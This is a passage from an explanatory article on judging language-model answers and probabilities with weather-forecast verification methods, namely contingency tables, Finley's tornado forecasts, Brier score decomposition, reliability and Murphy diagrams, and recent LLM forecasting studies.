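The answer rule explains part of the gap. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the divergence from 0.547 to 0.454 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini. Much of the remaining gap is unrelated to disagreement among people. On comments where everybody had chosen the same emotion, the four models still had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four models also chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did.

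The human figures are also rough, because three to five labels give only a coarse estimate of how a larger group would split. Even a perfect model would therefore not reach zero. All four models are small, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. It is better evidence that training matters, because the smallest model did best after learning from labelled examples. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) reports a similar result with images of digits. Networks came to mirror human uncertainty when trained on the spread of human labels, but not when trained on labels generated by another model.

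### Is a share of votes a probability?

The share of people who choose an answer can differ from the probability that it is correct. Suppose 40% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that gave Sydney 40% would match public opinion exactly, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to know the capital. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers use a model's probabilities to represent either quantity, often without saying which. If a model gives three labels a third each, those numbers could mean that people are evenly split or that the model can't do the task.

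These are probabilities of two different events, and each can be checked. One is that the model's answer is correct, and the other is that a randomly chosen reader would pick a given label. For the capital of Australia, only the first matters. For the sentence about the woman at the loom, there may be no correct answer beyond how readers interpret it, unless the dataset's creators set a rule that decides it. Baan and colleagues would use a model's probabilities to represent the spread of human labels and estimate the chance of error separately, for example with a second model trained to predict mistakes.

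This reply works only if the disagreement is genuine. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. People had labeled each post and highlighted the words that led them to their label. Among pairs of people who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially the same words, and the overlap was no lower than among pairs who agreed. We would expect this if people noticed the same things but disagreed about what counts as hateful, and carelessness explains it less well.

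Still, some labels are careless, and vote shares depend on who votes. Suppose two communities cast equal numbers of votes on a post, and everyone in one finds it offensive while nobody in the other does. A model that gives "offensive" a 50% probability matches the combined vote but is wrong about both communities.

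## What do weather forecasters' checks on yes-or-no forecasts show?

Anyone can look up whether it rained, whereas people may never agree on whether a post is offensive. Meteorologists check yes-or-no forecasts by sorting them into four groups, and an evaluator can do the same with a language model's yes-or-no answers.

| | It rained | It stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "rain" | Hit | False alarm |
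| Answer "no rain" | Miss | Correct negative |

Accuracy is the number of hits and correct negatives divided by the number of forecasts. Four other measures come from the same table:

Frequency bias = (hits + false alarms) ÷ (hits + misses)

Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

Frequency bias compares how often the forecaster predicted rain with how often it rained. A value of 0.5 means there were half as many rain forecasts as rainy days. The hit rate, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of rainy days that the forecaster predicted. The false alarm ratio is the share of rain forecasts that were wrong. The critical success index, also known as the threat score, leaves out correct negatives, so a forecaster gets no credit for dry days that were easy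 to predict.

A forecaster can easily improve one of these measures while making another worse. Someone who forecasts rain every day has a hit rate of 100%. *Common Verification Methods*, a survey from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, describes a set of temperature forecasts that missed several spells of extreme cold. Forecasting 10 degrees lower every time would have predicted all but one of them, but with far more false alarms.

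### Finley's tornadoes

Meteorologists learned to distrust accuracy in 1884, in a dispute that Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996). That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. His results for March to May were:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
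| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley does less well on the other measures, but he still does better than the forecaster who never predicts tornadoes. He had a hit rate of 55%, a false alarm ratio of 72% and a frequency bias of 1.96, so he forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred. His critical success index was 28 ÷ 123, or 0.228. Never forecasting a tornado gives a hit rate, a frequency bias and a critical success index of zero.

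Gilbert introduced the critical success index under another name in his reply, where he also criticised it. The index is higher for common events than for rare ones, and Finley's "no tornado" forecasts score 0.966 on it. Gilbert therefore proposed subtracting the hits expected by chance. If 100 tornado forecasts were scattered at random over the 2,803 cases, the expected number of hits would be 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or about 1.8. Subtracting 1.8 from both the top and the bottom of the fraction lowers Finley's score slightly, to 0.216.

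The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a different correction that November. He took the hit rate and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases for which Finley had forecast a tornado, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. He treated the forecasts as a mixture, some from a forecaster who is never wrong and the rest from one who guesses at random. By this reckoning, the forecaster who is never wrong supplied 52% of Finley's forecasts. Gilbert's corrected score and Peirce's are both zero for anyone who always gives the same answer.

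Finley's forecasts did contain information. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts but only 0.9% of the others, a ratio of about 33. He may have done slightly better than the table suggests. He warned that his roughly 800 reporting stations could not cover the districts fully, so some of the false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

Finley actually described conditions as "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, and even in favorable conditions a tornado was the less likely outcome. If he had known the frequency of tornadoes in each case, 28% in favorable conditions and 0.9% in unfavorable ones, and had always announced the more likely outcome, he would have said "no tornado" all 2,803 times. Greedy selection from these frequencies would therefore have produced the same constant forecast as in Gilbert's objection.

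### Three answer rules for the same beliefs

The calibrated model from the earlier example gave rain a 40% chance on 500 questions, and it rained on 200 of them. It gave rain a 10% chance on another 500, and it rained on 50 of those. The table below compares three ways of turning these probabilities into answers: choosing the more likely answer, drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities, and answering "rain" whenever the probability of rain exceeds 30%.

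| | Likelier answer | One random draw | "Rain" above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 85 | 200 |
| Misses | 250 | 165 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 165 | 300 |
| Correct negatives | 750 | 585 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 67% | 65% |
| Frequency bias | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 0% | 34% | 80% |
| False alarm ratio | undefined | 66% | 60% |
| Critical success index | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The counts for random draws are averages. On the 40% questions, the model outputs "rain" about 200 times, and it rains in 40% of those cases, which gives 80 hits. On the 10% questions, it outputs "rain" about 50 times, which adds 5 hits.

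The model's probabilities are identical in all three columns, so every difference in the table comes from the answer rule.

The rule that always answers "no rain" has the highest accuracy. If rain has probability *p*, the answer "rain" is right with probability *p* and "no rain" with probability 1 − *p*, so answering "rain" lowers expected accuracy whenever *p* is below 50%. Switching the 500 questions at 40% from "no rain" to "rain" gains 200 hits but loses 300 correct negatives, so accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. No rule based on these probabilities has higher expected accuracy than the greedy one. Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which may not suit someone deciding whether to cover a load of hay.

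The critical success index, however, is higher under the 30% rule. Saying "rain" on one more question adds, on average, *p* hits to the numerator and 1 − *p* false alarms to the denominator. The rest of the denominator, hits plus misses, stays the same because it equals the number of rainy days. The extra "rain" answer therefore raises the index if *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is larger than the index was before.

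For the questions at 40%, that ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, so answering "rain" on them raises the index from 0 to 0.36. For the questions at 10%, the ratio is only 0.11, and answering "rain" on those too would lower the index to 0.25. Since the index never exceeds 1, the cut-off that maximises it is never above a probability of 50%, and it can be far lower for events that are hard to predict. The rule that maximises the index can therefore overforecast considerably, and here it predicts rain twice as often as rain occurs.

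### A bias of 1 without skill

Random draws give a frequency bias of 1 in this example because a calibrated model's probabilities add up to the number of rainy days. A bias of 1 means only that there are as many misses as false alarms, so a poor forecaster who makes many of both can also have a bias of 1.

Someone who knows nothing about the weather and answers "rain" on 250 of the 1,000 questions, chosen at random, would have a bias of 1, about 62 hits and an accuracy of about 62%. Someone who answered "rain" on 250 dry days and "no rain" on all 250 wet ones would also have a bias of 1, but no hits.

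JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site run by an international working group, treats bias and skill as separate qualities. Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually an unskilled one such as random chance. The model's random draws show a little skill, with 85 hits compared with about 62 expected by chance. On Peirce's measure, the random draws score 0.12, the greedy answers score zero, and the 30% rule scores 0.40 despite its bias of 2.

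Real weather models can also have little bias and still be inaccurate. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested how well three AI models and the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. For wind records, the physics-based model had a frequency bias of 0.994, meaning it forecast almost exactly as many records as occurred. Yet it missed 62% of the records that occurred, and 62% of those it forecast did not occur. The two kinds of error fell in different places or at different times, but they were nearly equal in number, so they cancelled out in the frequency bias.

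The three AI models forecast too few records of every kind, with frequency biases between 0.10 and 0.60. Biegert and colleagues attribute this to training. Developers usually train such models to minimise average error, which pushes forecasts towards the mean or median of the possible outcomes and away from extremes such as records. A single central value hides unlikely outcomes in much the same way as greedy selection does, though the mechanism differs.

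When Biegert and colleagues split one of their scores into parts, they found that all four models separated record-breaking cases from ordinary ones about equally well, although one AI model was consistently somewhat worse. Most of the difference in their scores came from how high or low their forecasts were. The ranking also depended on the score. The physics-based model generally came first when only actual records were counted, because that test ignores false alarms. At longer ranges, it came last on a score that penalised false alarms more heavily than misses.

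### How weather services choose a category

Many users of weather forecasts want a category, such as "snow", rather than a list of probabilities. The US National Weather Service produces both. Its statistical guidance converts the output of physical weather models into probabilities for particular places, then chooses a category by comparing those probabilities with thresholds. This category is often not the most likely one.

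Allen, in *MRF-Based MOS Precipitation Type Guidance for the United States*, sets out the procedure for a system that began issuing forecasts in October 2000. If precipitation falls, it can be freezing (freezing rain or ice pellets, for example), snow, rain mixed with snow, or rain. The program works through these in order:

1. If the probability of freezing precipitation exceeds a first threshold, the category is "freezing".
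2. If not, the program adds the probability of snow. If the sum exceeds a second threshold, the category is "snow".
3. If not, it adds the probability of a mixture. If the new sum exceeds a third threshold, the category is "mixed".
4. Otherwise the category is "rain".

For each region and forecast range, the developers used past data to choose the thresholds that gave the highest critical success index while keeping the frequency bias between 0.98 and 1.02. The limit on bias prevents the overforecasting that the index would otherwise allow.

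Allen's sample bulletin, for Great Falls, Montana, contains several categories that greedy selection would not have chosen. The probability of rain in the table is 100% minus the other three probabilities.

| Hours ahead | Freezing | Snow | Mixed | Rain | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 25% | 29% | 30% | 16% | Freezing |
| 120 | 13% | 35% | 16% | 36% | Freezing |
| 192 | 1% | 39% | 10% | 50% | Mixed |

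At 120 hours, freezing precipitation was the least likely of the four types, but its 13% probability passed the first threshold. At 192 hours, the first two sums, 1% and 40%, were too low, but adding the 10% for a mixture raised the total to 50%, which passed the third threshold. "Mixed" is a reasonable compromise between snow and rain, though its own probability was only a fifth of rain's.

Freezing precipitation is seldom the most likely type, so greedy selection would give it a frequency bias well below 1. Lowering the threshold brings the number of announcements closer to the number of occurrences, but "freezing" then no longer means that freezing precipitation is the most probable type. In *Probabilistic Forecasting in Practice*, a course for forecasters, Dallavalle (2005) used a December 2004 bulletin for Baltimore that gave the category as "freezing" when freezing precipitation had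 a probability of 22% and rain had 61%.

Dallavalle also notes in the slides that the definition of the "best" category "depends on the user". The service has used different definitions for different kinds of weather. Ghirardelli and Glahn (2010) report in *The Meteorological Development Laboratory's Aviation Weather Prediction System* that, in its hourly guidance for airports, the service sets thresholds for cloud cover to achieve a frequency bias of 1, and thresholds for the height of the cloud base to achieve the highest critical success index within a permitted range of bias. They say the second aim is usually preferable for rare events with serious consequences, such as very low cloud at an airport.

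A threshold that works on average can fail at individual stations. The airport system used the same visibility thresholds across the whole country, and the results varied widely between stations. *User Evaluation Information for LAMP/GLMP v2.7* (Shafer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups stations by their frequency bias for visibility below one mile in 12-hour forecasts for the warm season. The lowest group had a bias of 0.25 or less, and the highest had a bias of 2.14 or more. Forecasts for several stations in West Virginia predicted poor visibility much too often.

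The developers derived separate thresholds for each group, which improved the bias most where it had been very high. The critical success index changed little at most stations. Trinidad Zigner, Shafer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Redevelopment of Thresholding Techniques to Improve LAMP Visibility Guidance* that this was because the new thresholds produced fewer forecasts of poor visibility but also removed some that would have been hits. The service introduced the new thresholds in September 2025 and withdrew them three weeks later because they had made the station forecasts inconsistent with companion forecasts on a map grid, as Manikin (2025) explains in *Changes and additions to LAMP station-based and gridded guidance*. The service postponed them to a later upgrade.

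An evaluator who can read a language model's probabilities could choose thresholds in the same way, using one set of questions to pick them and another to test them. She should check the bias separately for different kinds of question, since a model might predict rain too often for deserts and too rarely for coasts and still have an overall bias of 1. For questions with three or more outcomes, she can make a separate two-by-two table for each outcome.

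Thresholds can't always produce the desired bias, though. The model in the rain example uses only two probabilities, 10% and 40%, so no threshold gives a bias of 1. A threshold below 10% gives a bias of 4, one between 10% and 40% gives 2, and one above 40% gives 0.

### What the counts leave out

The threshold determines which probabilities become indistinguishable. Under the 30% rule, a model that gave rain a 99% chance on the first 500 questions would produce the same table as the calibrated model that gave it a 40% chance. Both would forecast rain 500 times and score 200 hits, even though the first would be severely overconfident.

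The National Weather Service avoids this loss by also publishing the probabilities. Allen's bulletins list them in the lines above the category, and an agency web page for airports plots each probability beside the threshold it has to reach. A forecaster at Great Falls could see that the probability behind "freezing" was 13%.

An evaluator who has only a model's greedy answers can't make that check. The calibrated model and the one that gave rain 1% on every question both have 0 hits, 250 misses, 0 false alarms and 750 correct negatives. The frequency bias of 0 correctly shows that rain is missing from the answers, but not whether it was also missing from the model's beliefs.

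## What do weather forecasters' checks on probabilities show?

An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind the answers can tell those two models apart, because one gave rain a 40% or 10% chance and the other always gave it 1%. Weather forecasters use scores and diagrams to judge probabilities directly, and these can also measure how much information an answer rule discards.

### The Brier score

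Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that forecasters still use most. The evaluator writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts this from the forecast probability, squares the difference and averages the results:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

A 40% forecast of rain scores 0.6² = 0.36 if it rains and 0.4² = 0.16 if it stays dry. Scores range from 0 for certainty in the right outcome to 1 for certainty in the wrong one, so lower is better. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

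Brier's original score added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no forecast scored twice what it does today. This sum is still useful when there are three or more outcomes. In the winter example, two models gave dry weather a 60% chance and both had an ECE of zero, although one had swapped the chances of rain and snow. On Brier's 0-to-2 scale, the correct model scores 0.515 and the other 0.695.

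Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but what they believed. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". A forecaster with no skill would score better by always giving the long-run frequency than by always naming the most frequent outcome. Brier's worked example has ten forecasts and three rainy days. On today's scale, where lower is better, the forecaster scored 0.095, a constant 30% would have scored 0.21, and "no rain" every time, read as 0%, would have scored 0.30.

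### Why an honest probability scores best

Suppose it rains with probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*. The score will be (1 − *p*)² if it rains and *p*² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use this identity in *Foresight Arena*, a design for a public forecasting contest between AI agents, to show that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities. The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. If the chance of rain is 40%, a forecast of 40% scores 0.24 on average, 50% scores 0.25 and 0% scores 0.40. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when the true probability is the only forecast with the best expected score.

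Squaring the differences matters because averaging the plain differences would favour rounding to the likelier outcome, which is what greedy selection does. A forecaster who believed in a 40% chance of rain would expect to score 0.48 by stating 40%, but a better 0.40 by stating 0%.

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show a related fault using 10,000 simulated product failures. One hypothetical forecaster used all the available information correctly, while another had the same information but expected failures too early and made its forecasts too narrow. The first forecaster did better on two strictly proper scores, but the second did better on a score equal to the forecast's probability density at the actual time of failure, because that score rewards putting too much probability near the most likely outcome.

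Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues classify accuracy as a proper but not strictly proper scoring rule in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). Forecasters can't improve their expected accuracy by misreporting their probabilities, but forecasts of 40% and 1% earn the same credit because both are below 50%.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score by stating the wrong probabilities, by failing to tell wet days from dry ones, or just by working somewhere with changeable weather. In 1973 Murphy split the score into three terms, one for each of these causes.

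We derive the split by grouping forecasts with the same probability. If the forecast in a group was *f* and rain followed with frequency *o*, the identity above gives the group an average score of (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). The reliability term is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all forecasts. Despite its name, it measures error, so zero is best.

The second part measures how mixed the outcomes still are within each group. If all the forecasts were in one group, it would equal *ō*(1 − *ō*), where *ō* is the overall frequency of rain. Dividing them into groups reduces it by the average of (*o* − *ō*)², which follows from a standard result about variances. The full split is therefore

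Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Resolution = average of (*o* − *ō*)²

Uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Larger groups count for more in the averages. Siegert explains the same terms more intuitively in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, by imagining that each forecast is replaced with how often the event occurred when that forecast was given. Reliability is how much this correction would improve the score, resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base-rate forecast, and uncertainty is the base-rate forecast's own score.

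Dimitriadis and colleagues used a newer version of the split to analyse solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017, and their results show why the parts are worth separating. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts scored 0.184, and those from a Trinity College Dublin system scored 0.193. The Korean forecasts were well calibrated, with an error term of 0.007, but had a resolution of only 0.035. The Dublin forecasts had a larger error term, 0.034, but a higher resolution, 0.052. The Dublin system was better at telling days with flares from days without them, so correcting its probabilities would have put it ahead.

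### The rain example, scored three ways

The calibrated rain model gave a 40% chance of rain on 500 questions and a 10% chance on another 500, and it rained in 250 of the 1,000 cases. The table gives scores for the model's belief, read from the token probabilities, and for two kinds of output. An output of "rain" counts as a forecast of 100% and "no rain" as 0%. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the score to the base-rate forecast's score, which is 0.1875.

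| | Belief | Greedy answers | Single sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Reliability (error) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1452 |
| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0027 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Skill against base rate | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.76 |

The belief's resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225, because the rain frequencies in its two groups, 40% and 10%, are each 15 points from the average of 25%. Greedy selection gives all 1,000 questions the same answer, so there is only one group and the resolution is zero. The answers therefore don't show that the model could tell wetter days from drier ones.

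Sampling produces the right number of "rain" answers but scores worse than greedy selection. It rained after 34% of the "rain" answers and 22% of the "no rain" answers. The two groups hardly differ, yet the scoring treats both answers as certain. For any calibrated model, a single sampled answer has exactly twice the expected Brier score of the probability it was drawn from.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) divides the score in another way that locates the fault more precisely. Its three terms measure errors in the forecasts' average, errors in how much they vary, and failure to vary with the outcomes. The sampled answers have the right average and the right amount of variation, so the first two terms are zero. The whole 0.33 is in the third term, because the answer is "rain" often enough but mostly on the wrong days. For the greedy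 answers, 0.0625 comes from the wrong average and 0.1875 from the lack of variation.

The belief and the answers come from the same model and concern the same days, so the difference between their scores, 0.25 − 0.165 = 0.085, is how much greedy selection worsened the score. Of this, 0.0625 comes from treating "no rain" as a 0% forecast, and an evaluator could eliminate this part by reading each "no rain" as a 25% chance of rain. The other 0.0225 is lost resolution, which she can't recover from the answers.

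Answering "rain" whenever the probability is above 30% gives an even worse score, 0.35, but the resolution is still 0.0225. A user who learned to read "rain" as 40% and "no rain" as 10% could recover the model's original probabilities. This works only because the model uses just two probabilities. If it used more, a yes-or-no answer would usually lose some resolution, whatever the threshold.

For a calibrated model, the loss from greedy selection on a yes-or-no question is the square of the minority outcome's probability. The loss is 0.16 when that probability is 40% and 0.01 when it is 10%, so nearly all of the total loss comes from close questions.

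The cost also separates models that give identical answers:

| Model's probability of rain | Score of belief | Score of greedy answers | Cost of answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 10% | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.085 |
| Always 25% | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Always 1% | 0.2451 | 0.25 | 0.0049 |

A small loss in score from rounding doesn't show that a model's probabilities were accurate. The 1% model loses little because its probability was almost as bad as its answers. Rounding can even improve a model's score, as when the model gives rain a 40% chance on days when the true chance is 5% and rounds down to "no rain".

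Murphy, whom Brown quotes, called ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency" and said it generally causes the largest possible loss of quality. The first claim fits greedy answers well, but the second is too strong for this example because sampling a single answer loses more quality.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event followed on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. According to METplus' *Reliability Plots*, a guide to weather verification software, points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. An exercise on the forecaster-training site MetEd uses a Canadian ensemble's two-day forecasts of unusual air pressure. The event followed 60% of the forecasts that gave it a 70%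 chance, so that point lies below the diagonal.

Brier's article tabulates 85 rain forecasts that would make a clear diagram:

| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

The points rise from left to right, so the forecaster could tell wetter periods from drier ones. But most are well below the diagonal, and a user would have done better to treat a forecast of "80% or more" as an even chance.

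Many diagrams also have a horizontal line at the event's overall frequency. Points on that line contribute nothing to resolution, because the event was as common after those forecasts as it was overall. The calibrated rain model has two points on the diagonal, one below this line and one above it. Its greedy answers have one point, at a forecast of 0% and a frequency of 25%. Its sampled answers have points at 0% and 100%, with frequencies of 22% and 34%, so the line joining them is nearly flat.

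The companion histogram shows how many forecasts the forecaster made at each probability. It therefore shows sharpness, which JWGFVR describes as the tendency to predict extreme values and as a property of the forecasts alone. Greedy answers, if read as certainties, are as sharp as forecasts can be, but in the rain example they have no resolution. The histogram also shows which points are based on too few cases. At Philadelphia, only 49 forecasts gave a probability of 40%. With so few cases, chance typically moves the frequency by about seven percentage points, so the observed 37% is compatible with perfect calibration.

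### Bins and small samples

Murphy's split is exact when every forecast in a group is identical. Language models can produce hundreds of different probabilities, so evaluators usually group them into ranges, or bins. If an evaluator put every forecast below 50% into one bin, the rain model's average forecast and the frequency of rain would both be 25%. Resolution would be zero, as it is under greedy selection. Reliability would also be zero, so the three terms would add up to 0.1875 instead of the true score of 0.165.

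Siegert explains that binned terms describe a different set of forecasts, in which the bin's average replaces each original probability. The three terms add up again when they are calculated as differences between scores, without changing the original forecasts.

Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because a few cases can produce an unusual frequency by luck. Simulated results in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's contest paper illustrate this. The names of real models in its tables are placeholders for invented forecasters, so the scores don't measure those models, but the right answers are known from the simulation's design. Each forecaster made about 350 predictions, sorted into ten bins. One forecaster chose probabilities at random and so had no true resolution, yet its measured resolution was 0.0091. Chance would produce about 0.006 on average with bins of this size. Similarly, a perfectly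 calibrated forecaster would show a reliability error of about 0.005 by chance, and the lowest in the table is 0.0051.

Comparing one forecaster with another takes more data than comparing one with chance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a contest needs about 350 predictions for an 80% chance of detecting that a forecaster beats the market price by 0.02 in Brier score, and about 1,400 if the advantage is 0.01. They assume that the forecaster's probabilities typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points.

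Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that analysts who choose their own bins can "fudge results", on purpose or by accident. Their method sets the bins from the data instead. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups whenever the event was less frequent in the group with the higher forecasts. If forecasts of a 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance of rain preceded a dry day, a wet day, a dry day and a wet day, the method would merge the middle two and give both a frequency of 50%. It assumes only that the event should not become less frequent as the forecast rises. The researchers also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance.

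### The logarithmic score

The other common strictly proper score, the logarithmic score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. When it rains after a 1% forecast, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. When it rains after a 0% forecast, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

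The calibrated rain model's average logarithmic score is 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the base-rate forecast and 1.16 for the model that always gives rain a 1% chance. The greedy answers, read as certainties, have an infinite score because they gave rain a 0% chance on 250 days when it rained. The sampled answers, read the same way, also have an infinite score.

This also happens to real forecasters. The Korean solar flare forecasts ranked third of four on the Brier score but had an infinite logarithmic score, which means at least one outcome occurred after a forecast had given it zero probability. Whether that should outweigh everything else is a matter of opinion. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, objected that the logarithmic score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible.

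For language models, the result can depend on how the evaluator measures the model's belief. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so unaltered token probabilities always have a finite logarithmic score. The score can be infinite if the model states "0%", or if the evaluator uses frequencies from repeated sampling and the outcome never appears in the sample. An outcome with a 1% probability fails to appear in 100 draws more than a third of the time.

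### Murphy diagrams

Both scores combine the interests of many possible users. Suppose a farmer loses four times as much from leaving hay uncovered in the rain as from covering it unnecessarily. The farmer should cover the hay whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%. Someone for whom the two mistakes are equally bad should act only when the chance exceeds 50%.

A Murphy diagram shows the average loss for every such threshold. At a threshold θ, each false alarm adds a loss of 2θ and each miss adds 2(1 − θ). The height of the curve at 50% is then the error rate, and the area under the curve is the Brier score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) named the diagrams after Murphy, who had drawn similar ones in 1977.

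The curves for the rain example have these heights:

| User acts above | Belief | Base-rate forecast | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

A user with a threshold above 40% loses nothing from greedy selection, because the model's belief would never have led them to act either. The farmer with a threshold of 20% loses twice as much with the greedy answers as with the belief. Sampling has a worse Brier score than greedy selection, but it is better for anyone with a threshold below 34%, because these users care more about misses and sampling correctly predicts some of the rain.

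*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes the same problem in a simulation. Neither an ideal forecaster nor one with distorted probabilities ever gave a chance above 50%, so their curves were identical at every threshold above 50%. The two would have tied on any score based only on those thresholds.

When two curves cross, the better forecast depends on the user's threshold. In the solar flare data, the Dublin system was better for thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecasts were better above 50%. Resolution alone can't settle such cases. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to recognise cancerous blood cells, notes that two sets of judgments with identical resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

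### What studies of language models have found

Recent studies mostly apply these methods to probabilities that models give in their written answers, partly because token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models answered each question with a probability, without access to news or the market price. On questions settled after June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base-rate forecast. Their skill was therefore 0.11 to 0.15, close to the rain model's 0.12. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, worse than the base rate. The larger one scored 0.210, too close to the base rate to show a difference.

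The base-rate forecast was hard to beat because it used the actual share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance. But some Claude models may have been trained on some of the outcomes. Sonnet 4.6's training data extended to January 2026, and 480 of the questions were settled between the end of Sonnet 4.5's training data and that date. Sonnet 4.6 still did no better than Sonnet 4.5. The Claude models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

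Li and colleagues also report Murphy's split for Claude Opus:

| | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Reliability (error) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |

The model's Brier score was lower on newer events because those questions were easier to forecast from the base rate alone. Uncertainty, which measures that difficulty, fell by 0.018, more than the score did. The model's calibration seems to have improved while its resolution declined, and its skill fell from 0.11 to 0.10. The error ranges for the two periods overlap, so the changes in calibration and resolution could be smaller than they appear.

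Uncertainty also makes scores from different question sets hard to compare. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Brier scores of 0.096 for expert human forecasters and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading models on ForecastBench, another benchmark. Comparing these with Li and colleagues' 0.19 would be misleading without the base-rate score for each set. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.0475 on a set where 5% of events happen and 0.25 on a set split evenly between "yes" and "no".

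Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, applied the split to a different event, whether the model's own answer was correct. Twelve models attempted 38 tasks and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including ability and the effort the task took. The researchers converted the ratings into probabilities and measured calibration error and resolution. Effort ratings were consistently less over-optimistic than confidence ratings, and their calibration varied less with model size.

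Effort and ability ratings were also generally better than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, while ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals did less well. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a better rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for a useless rating. The best rating beat confidence by 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points on average, depending on how hard the tasks were and whether the models were proprietary. Picking the best of several ratings may exaggerate the gain, but effort and ability were the best often enough that luck probably doesn't explain all of it. The ratings cover only the answer the model gave, so they don't show how much probability it put on any particular alternative.

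*Hindcast* (2026) replays past prediction markets and scores both a stated probability and a chosen option. The benchmark chooses the option by greedy selection, taking "yes" whenever the stated probability exceeds 50%.

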